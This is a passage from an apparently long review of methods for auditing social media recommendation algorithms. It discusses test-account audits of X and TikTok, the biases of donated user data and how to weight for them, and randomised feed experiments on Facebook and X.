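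Yet when the researchers estimated the effects for each persona separately, 26 of 252 were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. For all six types of tweet, they also rejected the hypothesis that no persona was affected. These results are compatible with the averages because opposite effects cancel out. If an older age raises the share of political tweets by two points for one persona and lowers it by two for another, the average effect is zero, as it would be if X ignored age.

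However, the personas did not all undergo the same change. One moved from Arizona to Texas and another from Louisiana to New York. One persona's age changed from 30–49 to over 65, and another's from 50–64 to under 30. Some of the variation in the effects of age and location may therefore reflect different changes rather than different responses to the same change. One persona moved from California to California, which X probably could not detect because the proxy service assigned addresses by state.

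Each combination of persona and profile also had only about 15 accounts. With so few accounts, the calculated margins of error tend to be too small, so too many results appear statistically significant. Morosini and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory. It gives auditors good reason not to treat an average of zero as proof of equal treatment, but it is much weaker evidence that X discriminates against any particular group.

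### From personas to users

An average over users would have to weight each persona by the share of users it represents. The study weights every account equally, and its 14 randomly drawn personas do not match the makeup of a country's population. Four of the personas belong to Pew's "Outsider Left", which makes up 10% of the American public. None belongs to the politically disengaged "Stressed Sideliners", who make up 15% of adults, and none was originally over 65. The political mix of accounts greatly affects the result for toxic tweets. Using the approximate shares above, their overall amplification would be a little under 20% if 30% of accounts leaned left, and 60% if 80% did.

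Better weights would correct the proportions of the personas but would not make each persona more realistic. Eighty accounts with the same prompt show how X responds to that prompt. Another thousand would make the estimate more precise, but would not show whether real people who fit the description behave the same way. The accounts were also new. X may rely more on the age or location listed in a profile when it has little other data about the user, so the effects could be different for someone with ten years of likes and follows.

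### Politics, vaccines and cooking on TikTok

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) tested whether TikTok gradually steers users towards or away from divisive subjects. They ran 64 accounts in September 2025 and four more in January 2026, all through proxies in the United States. Most of the accounts searched for one topic, such as vaccination, and watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos that took an assigned side. After a day's pause, they spent up to an hour a day in the For You feed for 15 days. GPT-4.1 assessed each video from its description and audio transcript, and the account interacted only with videos that matched its topic and side, except that the September accounts also liked any cooking video as a neutral comparison.

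Half of these accounts had watched cooking videos as well as their divisive topic during training. Cooking soon took over their feeds, and another 25 videos on the divisive topic after three days made little difference. The other half had trained only on the divisive topic, with eight accounts for each:

| Topic | Videos on the topic that eight accounts received in 15 days |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
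| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Politics stayed ahead of cooking throughout, while the other topics fell behind cooking. Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses subjects prone to misinformation. They argue that popularity alone can't explain the pattern, because leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics have similar numbers of uses. But total uses are a poor guide to how many new vaccine videos TikTok had to recommend in September 2025, since many of the posts may date from the pandemic. The accounts' behaviour also encouraged the shift towards cooking, because liking every cooking video gives TikTok good reason to recommend more, and many are available.

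Label errors matter most for rare topics. In a test on 350 videos, GPT-4.1 identified topics with 95% to 98% accuracy. The eight vaccine accounts probably received more than 9,000 videos in total, so if the model wrongly labelled even 1% of them as being about vaccines, those errors would make up most of the 126 videos given that label. Such errors are far too few to explain the contrast with the 5,117 political videos.

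Accounts trained on one side of US politics mostly kept receiving videos from that side, with no drift. The four accounts in January 2026 were trained equally on both sides and interacted with both, but they received mostly left-leaning videos, and the imbalance grew slightly over nine days. The reported p-value is very small, but it comes from repeated observations of only four accounts.

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) had found the opposite skew in 323 experiments with test accounts. According to PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*, accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did, and the Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the other side.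 The method does not always show a tilt to the right, since the same team had earlier found a left-leaning skew on YouTube, as its members recall in *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*.

TikTok may have changed its ranking between the two audits, but an unchanged ranking could also have produced both results. Pecher and colleagues note that the 2024 skew came mainly from videos attacking the other party. If attacks on the party in power do well, which neither audit tested, the same ranking would favour Republicans under Joe Biden and Democrats under Trump.

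### Advertising to minors

The DSA bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict things such as their interests. But content counts as an advertisement only if someone pays the platform to promote it, so the ban doesn't cover an influencer's paid praise for a lipstick. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) examined what this means in practice on TikTok.

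The researchers paired accounts aged 16 or 17 with accounts aged 20 or 21. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender, German location and interest, which was beauty, fitness or gaming. After a day of training, each account used TikTok for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025. The researchers dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani political disputes that both people and software struggled to label. The remaining six accounts received 7,095 videos. Using a model that examined three frames from each video, the researchers identified advertising in 1,346 of them.

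The study measures profiling by comparing accounts of the same age:

profiling effect = share of the account's ads that match its interest − share of ads on that topic among accounts with other interests

For example, 41 of the 44 promotions by creators and brands (93%) that the young gaming account received were about gaming. None of the 193 that the other two minors' accounts received were about gaming, so the profiling effect is 93 percentage points. The table gives the number of ads and the profiling effect for each account. "Formal" ads are those TikTok is paid to show. The rest are promotions by creators or brands, most of them unlabelled.

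| Interest | Formal ads, minor | Formal ads, adult | Other promotions, minor | Other promotions, adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 21 (−24 points) | 6 (+16) | 148 (+86) | 240 (+60) |
| Fitness | 0 | 301 (+10) | 45 (+84) | 233 (+67) |
| Gaming | 7 (+33) | 208 (+14) | 44 (+93) | 93 (+87) |

The minors' accounts received 28 formal ads, and the adults' accounts received 515. Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the letter of the ban. TikTok does seem to show minors far fewer formal ads, except in beauty, but 28 ads are too few to rule out profiling. In their own analysis, the young gaming account shows a statistically significant effect of 33 points, though this is based on only seven ads.

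The very large effects for other promotions could arise without TikTok targeting commercial videos in particular. These promotions are ordinary videos in the feed, and the accounts watched and liked every video they found on their topic. A feed full of make-up videos will contain make-up promotions. To show that TikTok targets commercial videos, the researchers would have to compare them with non-commercial ones. Their legal point doesn't depend on this comparison, since a system that selects videos by inferred interest delivers promotions to minors either way. Labelling errors probably don't explain the effects. Two people checked 113 videos and agreed with the model on the type of ad in about nine cases out of ten, which leaves too few errors to create gaps of more than 80 points. The larger uncertainty comes from having only one account for each combination of age and interest.

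### Repeating an audit after three years

Few researchers have repeated an earlier audit, but Mosnar and colleagues did so in January and February 2025. They mainly repeated *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022), which found that following a creator influenced the feed more than liking or watching videos. In the new audit, watching had the strongest influence.

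This could mean TikTok had changed its ranking, but the researchers found another possible explanation when they requested their accounts' records under EU data protection law. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same happened to ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. Pecher's and Solarova's teams also used the website, so their accounts' likes may not have counted either, although their viewing probably did.

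The answer also depended on the measure. One sign of personalisation is that an account is shown less popular, more specialised videos over time. Watching randomly chosen videos for longer did not seem to have this effect, since video popularity fell by 2% for those accounts and 38% for their controls. Watching longer had the largest effect only when hashtags were compared, and the average change in similarity between the accounts and their controls in that comparison was about two percentage points or less.

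TikTok banned five of the accounts during the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers had to give up. Auditors can see a ban, but they might never know if a platform showed a suspected bot a different feed instead. Bans could also bias the comparison if accounts with one kind of profile were banned more often than others. Morosini and colleagues checked for this on X and found that accounts with changed profiles stayed active for about as long as the rest.

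Repeating the work took about nine person-months, partly because one team's published code lacked essential parts and the link to another's no longer worked. The earlier teams also had not released the videos their accounts received, so Mosnar and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from TikTok's ranking and how much from the videos people were posting.

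## What do feeds collected from real users add?

Early audits disagreed about how TikTok treated the far-right German party AfD. According to Bruns's report on a conference talk, one audit found that TikTok recommended AfD content to the audit's bots more often than any other content, while another found this only for right-leaning users. To learn what TikTok showed German voters, researchers therefore asked real users for their feeds.

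Feeds collected from real users reflect years of follows and viewing that a test account doesn't have, and they record what users were shown rather than how they reacted. But they come only from people who agree to share them.

### Archives, browser extensions and screen recordings

*Fulfilling data access obligations* explains that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a platform holds about them. To donate this data, a user requests the archive, often waits several days for the file, and uploads it to the researchers. TikTok's archive includes a watch history with a time and a link for each video.

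The big advantages of an archive are that it covers the mobile app and goes back to before the user had heard of the study. According to *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, TikTok typically provides three months of viewing history and Instagram only seven days. However, researchers have to look up the linked videos afterwards, and some will have disappeared by then. The platform also decides what goes into the archive.

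A browser extension copies posts as the web page loads them, including their text and order, so researchers keep posts that are later deleted. It can also record what the user likes. But it works only in a desktop browser, and about two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* notes that nobody outside TikTok seems to know whether the feed works the same way on desktop and mobile. Extensions may also attract a less typical group of people. Clément Henin, a researcher quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022), expects only auditing enthusiasts to install them.

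The third option is to record the phone's screen. This captures the mobile app as the user sees it, including material that may be missing from an archive. But a recording consists of images, so researchers have to work out which post each one shows. The recording also includes private messages and anything else that appears on the phone, unless the software filters them out.

### A thousand Facebook accounts

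In 2020 The Markup, an American news organisation, built a panel called Citizen Browser. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* describes the panel's desktop application, which more than 1,000 paid participants in 48 states connected to their Facebook accounts. One to three times a day, the application opened Facebook in its own browser, signed in as the participant, and copied links, advertisements, reaction counts, and suggested groups and pages.

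The panel therefore recorded what Facebook served to real accounts, but not what their owners saw. The application did not track how far anyone scrolled and could not observe Facebook's phone app. Someone who used Facebook only at lunchtime might never have seen the feed the application collected at midnight.

Feeds from a few hundred real accounts can be enough to show that a platform broke a promise, even if those accounts don't represent its users. In January 2021, The Markup's journalists found that Facebook was still recommending political groups to panelists after promising to stop. Estimating how often Facebook made such recommendations to Americans in general is much harder.

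### French Twitter users and the accounts they followed

For their crowdsourced audit of Twitter, which supplied one of the baselines described earlier, Bouchaud and colleagues recruited French volunteers through newspapers, radio and Twitter advertisements. In return, volunteers received a report on the political diversity of their feed. The main analysis covered 463 people who used Twitter on a desktop between 3 March and 6 April 2023. A browser extension recorded their timelines.

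Toxic tweets took up a 49% larger share of the timelines than of the followed accounts' posts. For the 51 far-left participants, the ranking amplified far-left accounts by 22%. But for the 33 on the centre-right, it reduced the exposure of like-minded accounts by 24% and amplified accounts further to the right by 88%. There were too few far-right participants to analyse.

The researchers had a baseline for each person, which a donated watch history lacks, so they could separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom the person chose to follow. Milli and colleagues also asked users which tweets they wanted.

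### German TikTok users in an election

The German researchers worked with the broadcaster BR and two Stuttgart newspapers, which asked their audiences to donate TikTok archives around the February 2025 federal election. *TikTok Users' Encounters with Political Content during the 2025 German Federal Election* (Bruns, 2025) reports 981 completed donations, but only 688 contained a watch history, apparently because TikTok changed the structure of its archive during the study. Those histories covered about 2.8 million videos.

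*Political content and news exposure of German TikTok users* (Wedel, Pfiffner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 624 of the histories. On average, 5% of the videos in the two months before the election were political, and about 1% came from traditional news outlets. Most of the political videos matched the donor's preferences. The researchers found no clear evidence that TikTok favoured extreme political content, and no disproportionate amount of populist or right-wing material.

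According to the Stuttgarter Zeitung, about 80% of these donors voted for the Greens or the Left Party, which together won about a fifth of the national vote. Most were women, and most were well educated and in their twenties. The finding about right-wing content is therefore good evidence of what young left-wing users received, but it provides almost no evidence on whether TikTok pushed AfD videos to people already inclined towards the party, as one of the bot studies had suggested.

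Nor can the histories separate the ranking from the user's tastes. Men in the study received political videos twice as often as women, but they also followed more party accounts. An American analysis had the same problem. Men were 12.5% more likely to see videos about Donald Trump, and Damon McCoy, one of the researchers, called the division between algorithm and preference "one of those big questions" in NYU Tandon's *What’s in your TikTok feed?*

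*The Washington Post* collected a larger set of roughly 15 million videos from 1,100 readers over six months, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Spending hours on TikTok?* An analysis of nearly 900 American users, reported by *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2025), found mental health content "stickier" than many other topics. Watching one such video more easily led to others, and users found them harder to get rid of. This pattern appears over time within each person's feed, so it is more informative than a comparison of men and women. But people who watch a video about anxiety may be going through a bad month and keep watching similar videos. An experiment with test accounts could hold viewing behaviour fixed.

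### From invitation to donation

Projects that recruit through the media can't measure how many people ignored the appeal. Surveys can track how many of the people they invite take part, and the losses are large. *How Representative Are Data Donations?* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk by Ernesto de León about a study that invited about 4,600 members of a Dutch probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. About 500 of them (11%) donated data. About 95% of the people approached for Citizen Browser did not complete registration.

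Many people who agree to donate their data do not manage to do so. Keusch et al. (2024), in *Do you have two minutes to talk about your data?*, asked more than 900 German Facebook users for two files. About 80% were willing, but only about a third of those succeeded, or roughly 27% of everyone asked. Stated willingness is therefore a poor guide to who will end up in the data. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* compared people's answers to hypothetical requests with what they did nine months later and found a correlation of only 0.28.

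In the four-platform German study, researchers asked for users' archives twice. In August and September 2024, they asked 2,318 people who had reached the end of a survey and used at least one of TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. They offered €5 for the first archive and €3 for each further one. Only 297 (12.8%) donated anything. About six months later, 202 of those 297 either skipped the second survey or did not donate again.

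The samples become very small for a single platform. Of 845 TikTok users in the first survey, 49 donated a TikTok archive, and only eight donated one in both surveys. The second round also brought in new donors, but a study of how individual TikTok feeds changed between the surveys would have had only those eight people.

Donors could also delete entries before submitting their files, and 40 of the 297 did, usually removing a large part of whatever category they chose. They deleted searches, comments and the names of people they followed, but never their TikTok watch histories, probably because a list of links reveals little at a glance. People who feel uneasy about their viewing seem more likely to withhold the whole archive, and then researchers can't tell what is missing.

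Extensions are easier to install but easy to remove. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment that used an extension to rerank feeds, recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 (55%) kept it for at least a week.

### How donors differ from everyone else

The Markup published the makeup of its panel for December 2020. Its benchmark was the American population rather than Facebook's users.

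| | Citizen Browser panel | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 61% | 51% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 6% | 16% |
| No education beyond high school | 16% | 38% |
| Aged 45 to 64 | 41% | 33% |
| Biden's share of Biden and Trump voters | 68% | 52% |

(The last two rows are recalculated. The Markup's own age comparison gives 25%, because it includes children in the national total.)

Donors' biases differ between studies, so researchers can't apply one standard correction. Hase and Haim (2024), in *Can We Get Rid of Bias?*, cite evidence that people on the left and those interested in politics are more likely to provide data. De León's Dutch donors, however, were less left-leaning than the sample they came from, as well as older, more educated, more trusting of science and better with digital tools. *The blind spot in data donations* likewise found that age and digital skills mattered in the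 Netherlands, but that privacy concerns and trust did not. This suggests that some non-donors would be willing to donate but can't work out how.

In experiments with 345 students and 2,039 members of an online panel, Hase and Haim tried technical help, personalised incentives, and an appeal to the data's value for society. None of these effectively reduced the refusals or the resulting bias.

A skewed sample can still be useful for studying relationships between variables. De León compared the donors with the full Dutch sample and found that correlations between people's characteristics and their use of news, social media and search engines were often similar, although some changed direction. If older people use more news in both groups, a shortage of young donors does little harm to that finding but much more to an estimate of how much news the average person sees.

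### Weighting by age and party

Suppose researchers want to know how much of TikTok users' feeds is politics and how much is gambling. In this invented example, the platform has equal numbers of users in four groups, but young left-wing users are the most willing to donate their feed data.

| Group | Share of users | Share of donors | Weight | Politics in feed | Gambling in feed, all users | Gambling in feed, donors |
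|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, left | 25% | 50% | 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Young, right | 25% | 12.5% | 2 | 6% | 5% | 2% |
| Older, left | 25% | 25% | 1 | 6% | 5% | 2% |
| Older, right | 25% | 12.5% | 2 | 2% | 5% | 2% |

Within each group, donors see as much politics as non-donors. The unweighted donor average is 7.5% because the most political group is overrepresented among donors. Weighting each group back to 25% gives the correct figure, 6%.

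Gambling videos are different because weighting the groups doesn't correct the estimate. In every group, a quarter of users like gambling videos, which fill 20% of their feeds, and the other users get none, so the true average is 5%. But the users who like these videos are embarrassed and donate at a third of the rate of the others, so they make up only 10% of donors. The donors' average is therefore 2% in each of the four groups. Weighting only changes how much each group counts, so the weighted average is also 2%.

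For any group, the error is

donors' average − true average = cov(p, y) ÷ average p

where p is a person's probability of donating, y is the share of that person's feed taken up by the topic, and cov is the covariance, which is negative when people with more of the topic donate less. Weighting by age and party works only if the covariance is zero among people of the same age and party. For politics in this example it is. For gambling the error is −3 percentage points.

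Researchers could reduce this error by asking everyone about gambling videos before requesting the archive, then weighting on the answers as well. This requires the people most embarrassed by the question to answer honestly, and researchers to know in advance which topics affect donation. Hase and Haim point out that such corrections generally rest on assumptions that are often impossible to test.

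### How many donors are enough?

It depends on how much users differ. The French Twitter audit gives a rough idea. Its estimate that the ranking amplified far-left accounts for far-left users by 22% came with a 95% interval from 5% to 43%, or about 19 points either way. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of people, so narrowing this one to 5 points would take about

51 × (18.8 ÷ 5)² ≈ 720

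far-left participants. At the same political mix, the whole panel would need about 6,500 people instead of 463. An average across all users needs far fewer people than a comparison between political groups.

The German TikTok histories averaged about 4,000 videos each, which is already enough to measure one person's share of political videos quite precisely, so recording more of each person's feed would add little.

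Recruiting more donors doesn't remove donor bias either. In the gambling example, increasing the number of donors from 100 to 10,000 would shrink the margin of error from about 1.2 points to about 0.12, but the estimate would still be 2%.

Simulations can test other parts of an audit, because the researcher knows exactly how the ranking works. *Auditing the audits* used data from the same French extension, which 2,258 people had installed and 739 had used on Twitter by January 2024. The researchers trained models on 16.7 million displayed tweets to predict likes and retweets, then simulated two feeds for 6,363 real accounts over 15 days, one ranked by predicted engagement and one chronological. The simulation shows how much an audit's result depends on whose feeds it includes and how it collects them. It can't show how large a panel should be, because the researchers did not vary the number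 of users.

One test examined accounts that follow few others, as test accounts often do. For accounts following 10 to 100 others, the median tweet was 2.8 hours old in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours old in the ranked one. For accounts following a realistic number, the medians were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours. An audit using accounts that follow few others would have greatly understated how much older the ranked tweets were.

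The results also depended on how many tweets were collected. Among the top ten tweets, the variety of authors, measured by perplexity, was 40% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed. With session lengths taken from real users, it was 30% lower.

The political results are the most relevant to donor bias. Averaged over all simulated users, the ranking amplified tweets by far-right members of the French parliament by 70%, and right-wing politicians generally gained more than left-wing ones. When the researchers separated users by their politics, they found that the ranking mostly favoured politicians the user already agreed with. Far-left users, for example, saw 42% more tweets from Communist members and 31% fewer from the centrist governing party. They also saw more from some far-right members, who shared their hostility to elites. A panel with too many left-wing donors could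 therefore produce a different overall result for the same ranking.

The choice of measure could reverse a result. In the ranked feed, far-left users saw 34% more tweets from members of the far-left party LFI, but 10% fewer of these users saw at least one such tweet. The Twitter holdout study counted people reached, and by that measure this would have appeared as suppression.

### The people who did not agree to take part

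A Facebook feed contains friends' photographs, comments and birthdays, and the person who donates it can't consent for those friends. Cambridge Analytica also obtained data about people through their friends.

Citizen Browser's software automatically removed names, profile pictures, comments and friends' details. Nobody at The Markup looked at the raw captures, which the system deleted after a month, and an outside security firm checked the code. Because this redaction left only shared links, advertisements, groups and pages in the database, journalists could not use it to study how Facebook ranked friends' photos against news.

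TikTok watch histories are less sensitive than lists of followed accounts because they mostly point to videos by strangers. Researchers can avoid collecting the lists unless a study needs them, but without them it's harder to tell whether a user saw a political account because they followed it or because TikTok suggested it.

Platforms have opposed these projects on privacy grounds. Before the 2020 election, Facebook demanded that New York University end its Ad Observatory, whose volunteers installed an extension that copied the political ads they saw. In August 2021 the company disabled the researchers' accounts. It argued that the extension collected information about people who had not installed it, and the researchers replied that those people were advertisers. The same summer, AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, ended a project that collected volunteers' Instagram feeds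 after what it called threats from Facebook.

AlgorithmWatch argues in *Risky business* that audits without a platform's cooperation are one of the few ways to check the data platforms supply. Its later TikTok project asked users to donate their data. Having users request an archive of their data from the platform offers better legal protection than collecting it with a browser extension, because the GDPR obliges the company to provide a copy.

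But the company can still change the file. The German election study lost nearly 300 watch histories because TikTok changed its file. Facebook also changed its archive during the second round of the four-platform study, and the researchers' software failed to read an unknown number of donations. There is no evidence that either company did this to obstruct research. A team can limit the damage by downloading a fresh archive every few days during collection and checking that its software can still read it.

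## Do randomised experiments agree with outside findings?

A donated feed may be full of politics because of the ranking or because of the accounts its owner chose to follow. A randomised experiment can separate these causes by assigning feeds at random. If 2,000 people are assigned by coin toss to a ranked or a chronological feed, the two groups will have similar tastes and histories on average, so any later difference too large to be luck must come from the feeds.

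Such an experiment measures what happens to people when their own feed changes and everyone else's stays the same. What happens when a platform changes the feed for everyone is a different quantity:

individual effect = E[Y(ranked, others ranked) − Y(chronological, others ranked)]

system-wide effect = E[Y(ranked, others ranked) − Y(chronological, others chronological)]

Y is an outcome, such as the share of angry posts a user sees, and E is the average over users. In each pair of round brackets, the user's own feed comes first.

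Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of publishers' posts are angry because publishers have learnt that the ranked feed promotes such posts. Angry posts make up 40% of what users of that feed see. Researchers move 1,000 people to a chronological feed, where the share is 30%, so the individual effect is 10 percentage points. If the platform moved everyone, angry posts would lose their ranking advantage and publishers might cut them to 20%, which would make the system-wide effect 20 points. The system-wide effect could also be smaller than the individual one, because chronological order favours frequent posting and publishers might respond with many hasty, angry posts.

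### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

Andrew Guess of Princeton and 16 other outside academics worked with Meta's researchers to study the 2020 US presidential election (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The first four papers appeared in July 2023. One of them, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), reports an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who agreed to take part. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group on each platform had a chronological feed, while the control group kept the usual ranking. Meta changed the feeds itself, so participants did not have to remember to use a particular setting.

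The chronological groups spent much less time on the platforms and engaged with fewer posts. On Facebook, they saw 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources, but also more from moderate sources. Despite these changes, surveys detected no effect on how far apart participants were on political issues or on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

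*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, from the same collaboration, reports an experiment that reduced how much users saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups. Users also saw fewer uncivil posts and less from sources that repeatedly post misinformation, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Another experiment removed reshared posts from users' feeds and also had no detectable effect on polarisation.

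### The ranking changed during the experiment

Facebook's normal ranking changed during those months. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 "break-glass" changes, temporary emergency measures intended to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

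Bagchi and colleagues checked whether the measures had made a difference, using the table of shared links that Facebook had prepared for academics. They sorted over a thousand news sources by ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses factual reporting, and tracked the untrustworthy sources' share of all news views. This share was about 24% lower from election day, 3 November, until 8 March 2021. Ratings from NewsGuard gave similar results.

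This matters because the experiment had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one (almost exactly the same gap as the 68.8%, measured from the other side). Some simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much of that gap the measures could explain. The period of lower views overlapped with 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the measures caused the whole 24% drop and affected only the ranked feed, then without them the ranked feed would have had

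0.591 ÷ (40/91 + 51/91 × 0.76) = 0.68

times as much untrustworthy content as the chronological feed. The gap would have been 32% instead of 41%. Applying the 24% to the whole experiment lowers it to 22%. On these assumptions, the ordinary ranking also showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have, though its advantage was smaller than the published figure suggests.

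The assumptions are rough because Bagchi and colleagues counted links to poorly rated websites, whereas Guess and colleagues counted every post by sources with at least two misinformation reports. The 24% is also a before-and-after difference without a comparison group, so it has the same weakness as page-level series. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge of misinformation around the election may have affected it.

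Courthouse News reported that *Science* published the critique with an editorial and a reply from the original authors. Their paper had warned that the results might have been different with another ranking system. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly said it was changing its algorithm, but that the researchers had not discussed the changes much. The editor decided that no correction was needed, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta said it had been open with the researchers, and both Meta and its research partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions.

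The experiment is still a valid comparison between a chronological feed and the ranking Facebook used that autumn, because users were assigned to feeds at random. Bagchi and colleagues showed that this ranking was probably unusual, so readers can't assume that the 40.9% figure applies to an ordinary month. They did not show that the ordinary ranking promotes untrustworthy news. The finding on attitudes seems less vulnerable, because without the measures the two feeds would probably have differed less in untrustworthy content, leaving less reason to expect an effect on opinions through that route.

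The exchange also shows that outside data can be useful alongside an experiment. The researchers had registered their design in advance, but platforms do not register changes to their ranking, and the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 measures are still not public.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

Platforms rarely agree to take part in experiments, as CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment without X's agreement, using the choice X already offered between its ranked "For you" tab and its chronological "Following" tab. Through the polling company YouGov, they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and paid them to keep to a randomly assigned tab. The experiment ran from July to September 2023 and lasted about seven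 weeks for each participant. Of 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the final one.

About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who installed a browser extension that let the researchers check, 89% had their assigned setting. The study mainly reports the effect of being assigned to a feed, which understates the effect of using it. If 85% of each group complied and everyone else used the other feed, the groups differed by 70 percentage points in actual use, so the effect of use would be about 1.4 times the effect of assignment.

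Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in one, turning the ranking on for some chronological-feed users and off for some ranked-feed users. The table gives the results for selected outcomes at the end of the experiment.

| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
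|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to Republicans' issues (average score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Consider the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Do not view President Zelensky of Ukraine positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the ranking on made people's views more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning it off did not reverse this shift, as the index rose by 0.02, give or take about 0.04, among people who left the ranked feed. Neither switch detectably changed party identification or affective polarisation. The shift in views seems to have come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

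Gauthier and colleagues' result is compatible with that of the Meta experiment by Guess and colleagues. Both teams found no effect on attitudes when they took ranking away from people who were used to it. The Meta experiment had no group that went from a chronological feed to a ranked one.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the ranked feed leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts remain in their feeds after they switch the ranking off. Some direct evidence supports this. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never left the chronological one. But by the study's measure, only about one in ten long-term users of the ranked feed followed any conservative account, so most of those who switched it off had no such accounts whose posts could remain.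 People's opinions may also persist after they stop seeing the posts that formed them. Or the minority who choose a chronological feed may react differently to what they see. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other known characteristics, but could not rule out differences in personality.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between tabs changes many things about a feed at once, whereas Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one kind of post. Their browser extension intercepted X's ranked feed before it appeared on screen, and a language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile. Before the intervention,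 hostile posts made up 10.6% of the feed.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans completed the ten-day experiment. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. In one trial, with 727 people, it then pushed hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds. In the other, with 529, it added extra hostile posts that matched the user's politics. The extension reranked feeds automatically, so compliance depended on people using X on the web, as they had agreed, rather than on their phones.

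Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91.2% in the first trial and rose by 23.1% in the second, compared with the control groups. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than the controls (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees cooler (0.2 to 4.8). In brief surveys inside the feed, participants also reported less anger and sadness in the first trial and more in the second, but these emotional effects had faded by the end.

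A 91% cut and a 23% increase had estimated effects of about the same size, which is odd. Perhaps the inserted posts had a stronger effect because they came from other participants' feeds and always agreed with the reader. But the intervals are so wide that one true effect could be several times the other.

The preprint of *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* reported no significant effect on engagement. In the final version, which *Science* published in 2025, people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. The main result stayed the same. The summary in the paper's data record gives a two-point shift in affective polarization, with no detectable difference between the parties.

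*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a larger experiment, which ran for six months from September 2024 to February 2025. It assigned 9,386 desktop users to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, each applied across Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. Some of the alternatives promoted posts that showed compassion or curiosity, or that would probably appeal to both parties. Another added news from 95 credible sources.

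Averaged over the five alternatives, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. This is not directly comparable with the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment, which measured only feelings towards the other party, because part of the change here came from people feeling less warmth towards their own. The largest reductions came from adding news (0.044) and from a ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones (0.042). Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, and participants reported slightly worse experiences overall.

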